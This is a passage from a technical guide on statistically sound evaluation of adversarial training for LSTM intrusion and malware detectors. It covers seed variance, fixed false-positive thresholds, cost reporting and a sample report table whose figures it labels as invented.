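If 100 of the 1,000 sequences each have two equally likely outcomes, the standard error is only half a percentage point. Using too few restarts can distort the result much more. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) measured this effect for several attacks on image networks. Its own attacks were only 4% less effective with one setting instead of eight, but 15% to 19% less effective when the repetitions were also cut from five to one.

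The developer should keep the worst result for each sequence rather than average over repeated runs, and then repeat the whole procedure a few times with new random numbers to see whether the gain changes. Averaging suits tests of language models, where repeated answers to a question are equally valid samples.

### Why one training run per model is not enough

The interval from 9.5 to 14.5 points describes how these two networks would compare on other sequences, which is enough to decide whether to replace one with the other. It doesn't show that adversarial training would produce a similar gain if the networks were trained again, because the result also depends on the seed, which the software uses to generate the initial weights, the order of the data and other random choices.

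Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, trained LSTMs that label words in text and repeated each configuration with a second seed. The median difference in F1 score was below one point on all their tasks, but in one extreme case the score fell from 82.5% to 74.3%. They also retrained two published systems many times. The published scores were 91.21% and 90.94%, but the system with the higher published score had a median of 90.64% after retraining, compared with 90.81% for the other.

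Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of data caused more variance than the initial weights, usually over twice as much. Tuning the settings contributed about as much as the initial weights. They recommend varying all of these together, including the split into training and test data.

Both studies measured performance on unaltered inputs, but robustness can vary much more. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small image networks that differed only in their seeds. The standard deviation was 0.057 points for clean accuracy but 28.9 points for certified accuracy at a budget of 0.007. Average certified accuracy fell from 82% at a budget of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so a seed that shifts a network's curve by 0.001 can change its certified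 accuracy by about 30 points. Reporting the whole curve of certified accuracy against budget makes such a result much easier to interpret.

Le and Cao compare this spread with 11 papers that claim improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without giving intervals. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Le and Cao trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and hardened image networks vary much less under attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation of 0.18 points around a robust accuracy of 52.6% over five runs of adversarial training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. It would be risky to assume hardened LSTMs are equally stable.

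To continue the example, suppose that the developer trains five pairs of LSTMs. Each pair has a new seed and a new split of the data, and its two models face the same 1,000 test sequences. The gains are 12, 5, 15, 9 and 14 points. With mean $\bar g=11$ and standard deviation $s=4.1$, the 95% interval from Student's t distribution is

$$\bar g\pm t_{4}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5}=11\pm2.78\times\frac{4.1}{2.24}=11\pm5.0$$

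This interval is twice as wide as the one from a single pair. The test sample alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so most of the spread must come from training. With the same spread, the interval would be ±10 points for three pairs and ±2.9 points for ten.

If all five pairs used the same test sequences, the t interval would omit the uncertainty from choosing those sequences. Treating the results as 5,000 independent tests would be worse, making the interval far too narrow. The developer also shouldn't report only the best run. In one of Reimers and Gurevych's experiments, the run with the best validation score reached 90.31% on test data, while the second best reached 91.00%.

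### Holding the false-positive rate fixed

A detector can catch more altered attacks simply by raising more alarms. Suppose that the scores of harmless sequences and altered malicious sequences follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 1.5, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. With an alarm threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 1% of harmless sequences and 20% of altered attacks. Lowering the threshold to 1.97 raises these shares to 2.4% and 32%, a 12-point gain in detection without any additional training.

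Adversarial training with extra malicious examples can have the same effect. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) found that hardened models tended to miss less malware but raise more false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites two earlier experiments in which adversarial training raised the false-positive rate to 67% for Android malware detection and as much as 85% for PDF malware detection. A detector that flagged 85% of files at random would also catch about 85% of attacks, whatever the attacker changed.

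To compare two models fairly, the developer gives each its own threshold:

1. Score a set of harmless validation sequences with each model. If there are several attack classes, use one minus the probability of "harmless" as the score.
2. Set each threshold so that 1% of those sequences score above it.
3. Keep the thresholds fixed and run every attack afresh against the resulting decisions.
4. Measure the false-positive rate again on separate harmless sequences, and report it for both models.

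The validation set has to be large because, at a 1% false positive rate, the two highest scores among 200 harmless sequences determine the threshold. Estimating a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points requires about 9,500 harmless sequences. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of malicious software packages, uses this kind of comparison and reports the detection rate at 1% false positives on both unaltered and adversarial test sets.

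### Clean accuracy and computing cost

A report of the gain should include both models' clean accuracy, measured at the thresholds used for the attacks. The comparison is fair only if the baseline was trained until more ordinary training would no longer improve it. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), adversarial training slightly increased a malware detector's clean accuracy, but the hardened model had also trained for 15 more iterations than the baseline, which may explain some or all of the increase.

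A paper should report the training time per run, the hardware, the number of runs and the time the attacks took. Seconds per epoch are useful only if readers know the processor, so it helps to report the number of forward and backward passes per sequence as well. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* gives both the time and the processor. Its proposed method raised average robust accuracy by 2.3 points over ordinary adversarial training and increased the time per epoch only from 81 to 83 seconds.

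### The November 2026 study of intrusion detectors

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) is a good example to follow for such a report, although none of its four detectors is recurrent or was adversarially trained. The detectors are a random forest, XGBoost (another ensemble of decision trees), a convolutional network and a transformer. They classify connections using 82 summary statistics, 42 of which the attacker may alter. The study compares how often each detector catches altered versions of known attacks with how often it catches a family of attacks absent from its training data.

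Each detector's threshold gives 1% false positives on 20,000 harmless validation connections, and the rates on separate test data were all within 0.1 points of that target. Each of the five seeds changes the data split and the samples as well as the initial weights. The table shows the average detection rates in percent. The rate for altered attacks is the lowest that any attack achieved with a budget of up to 0.2, which lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature:

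| Detector | Altered known attacks | Unseen attack families | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 23.5 ± 7.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 59.5 ± 6.7 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 | 65.0 ± 12.8 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | 71.8 ± 8.7 |

The gaps of 24 to 72 points are significant for all four detectors after Holm's correction for multiple tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The correction matters more elsewhere in the study, where 360 McNemar tests each cover one combination of detector, attack, budget and seed. Without it, about 18 of these tests would look significant by chance even if no attack had any effect.

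Zaro also avoids counting five runs of each of four detectors as 20 independent detectors. Counting them that way would make robustness appear to predict the detection of unseen attacks, with a p-value below 0.001, whereas a test on the four averages gives 0.21. Averages can also hide important differences between runs. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic with one seed and none with the other four, which the study's table summarises as 17.6 ± 49.0. This interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a detection rate, so listing the five values is more informative.

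The size of the gap depends on the budget and the weighting. At a budget of 0.5, the strongest attack reduced the convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%, which is below its rate for unseen families. The gaps shrink to between 15 and 57 points when families are weighted by their number of connections instead of equally. But at the smaller budgets, the main result held on a second dataset, with gaps of 16 to 68 points for three detectors.

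A hardened LSTM's gain against altered known attacks therefore does not establish a gain against new ones. The developer has to test that separately by leaving out one attack family at a time and retraining both models, and should again report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, meaning that a random port scan had a 94.9% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless connection, but it caught only 10% of the scans at a 1% false-positive rate.

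### A completed report for an invented LSTM

A report should let other people repeat the test and try to refute its claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that the report must therefore state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, since otherwise there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim. The table below contains only invented figures for a hypothetical LSTM, including the five gains from the example above. Arrows point from the baseline to the hardened model, and brackets show 95% intervals over the five runs.

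| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and task | LSTM with two layers of 128 units; reads up to 200 packets and classifies the connection as harmless or malicious |
| Attacker | Knows all the weights; wants malicious connections to pass as harmless |
| Allowed changes | Lengthening the attacker's own packets and the gaps before them, each by at most the budget on a scale from 0 to 1; no added, removed or reordered packets |
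| Test data per run | 1,000 malicious connections, each from a different infected machine; 40,000 harmless connections |
| Repetition | Five pairs of models with new seeds and data splits; both models in a pair face the same connections |
| Training | 50 epochs for both models; the hardened model trains on ten steps of projected gradient descent per batch, at a budget of 0.1 |
| Attacks | Projected gradient descent (500 steps, ten random starts, softened gates); Carlini-Wagner (ten weights, 1,000 steps each); query attack (20,000 queries); transfer from a GRU and from the other model; 10,000 random changes |
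| Choice of attack settings | Best of five step sizes, chosen separately for each model on validation data |
| Malicious connections detected, no attack | 96% → 95%; change −1 point (−2 to 0) |
| Worst case over all attacks, budget 0.02 | 78% → 84%; gain 6 points (2 to 10) |
| Worst case, budget 0.05 | 45% → 58%; gain 13 points (7 to 19) |
| Worst case, budget 0.1 | 21% → 32%; gain 11 points (6 to 16); by run: 12, 5, 15, 9, 14 |
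| Worst case, budget 0.2 | 6% → 9%; gain 3 points (−1 to 7) |
| Worst case, budget 0.4 | 0% → 0% in every run |
| Run 1 at budget 0.1, by connection | Both correct 170; newly withstood 150; newly lost 30; both wrong 650 |
| Training attack alone, budget 0.1 | 27% → 49%; 22 points (15 to 29), which overstates the gain |
| False positives | Threshold set for 1% on 20,000 harmless validation connections; measured on test data: 1.0% → 1.1% |
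| Clean accuracy | 98.9% → 98.8% |
| Computing cost | Training: 3 → 33 hours per run on one graphics processor; attacks: 20 hours per model; no change in classification time |
| Known failures | No gain for port scans at any budget; with ten added packets, which the allowed changes exclude, detection is 12% → 13%; for attack families left out of training, 41% → 38%, change −3 points (−15 to 9) |
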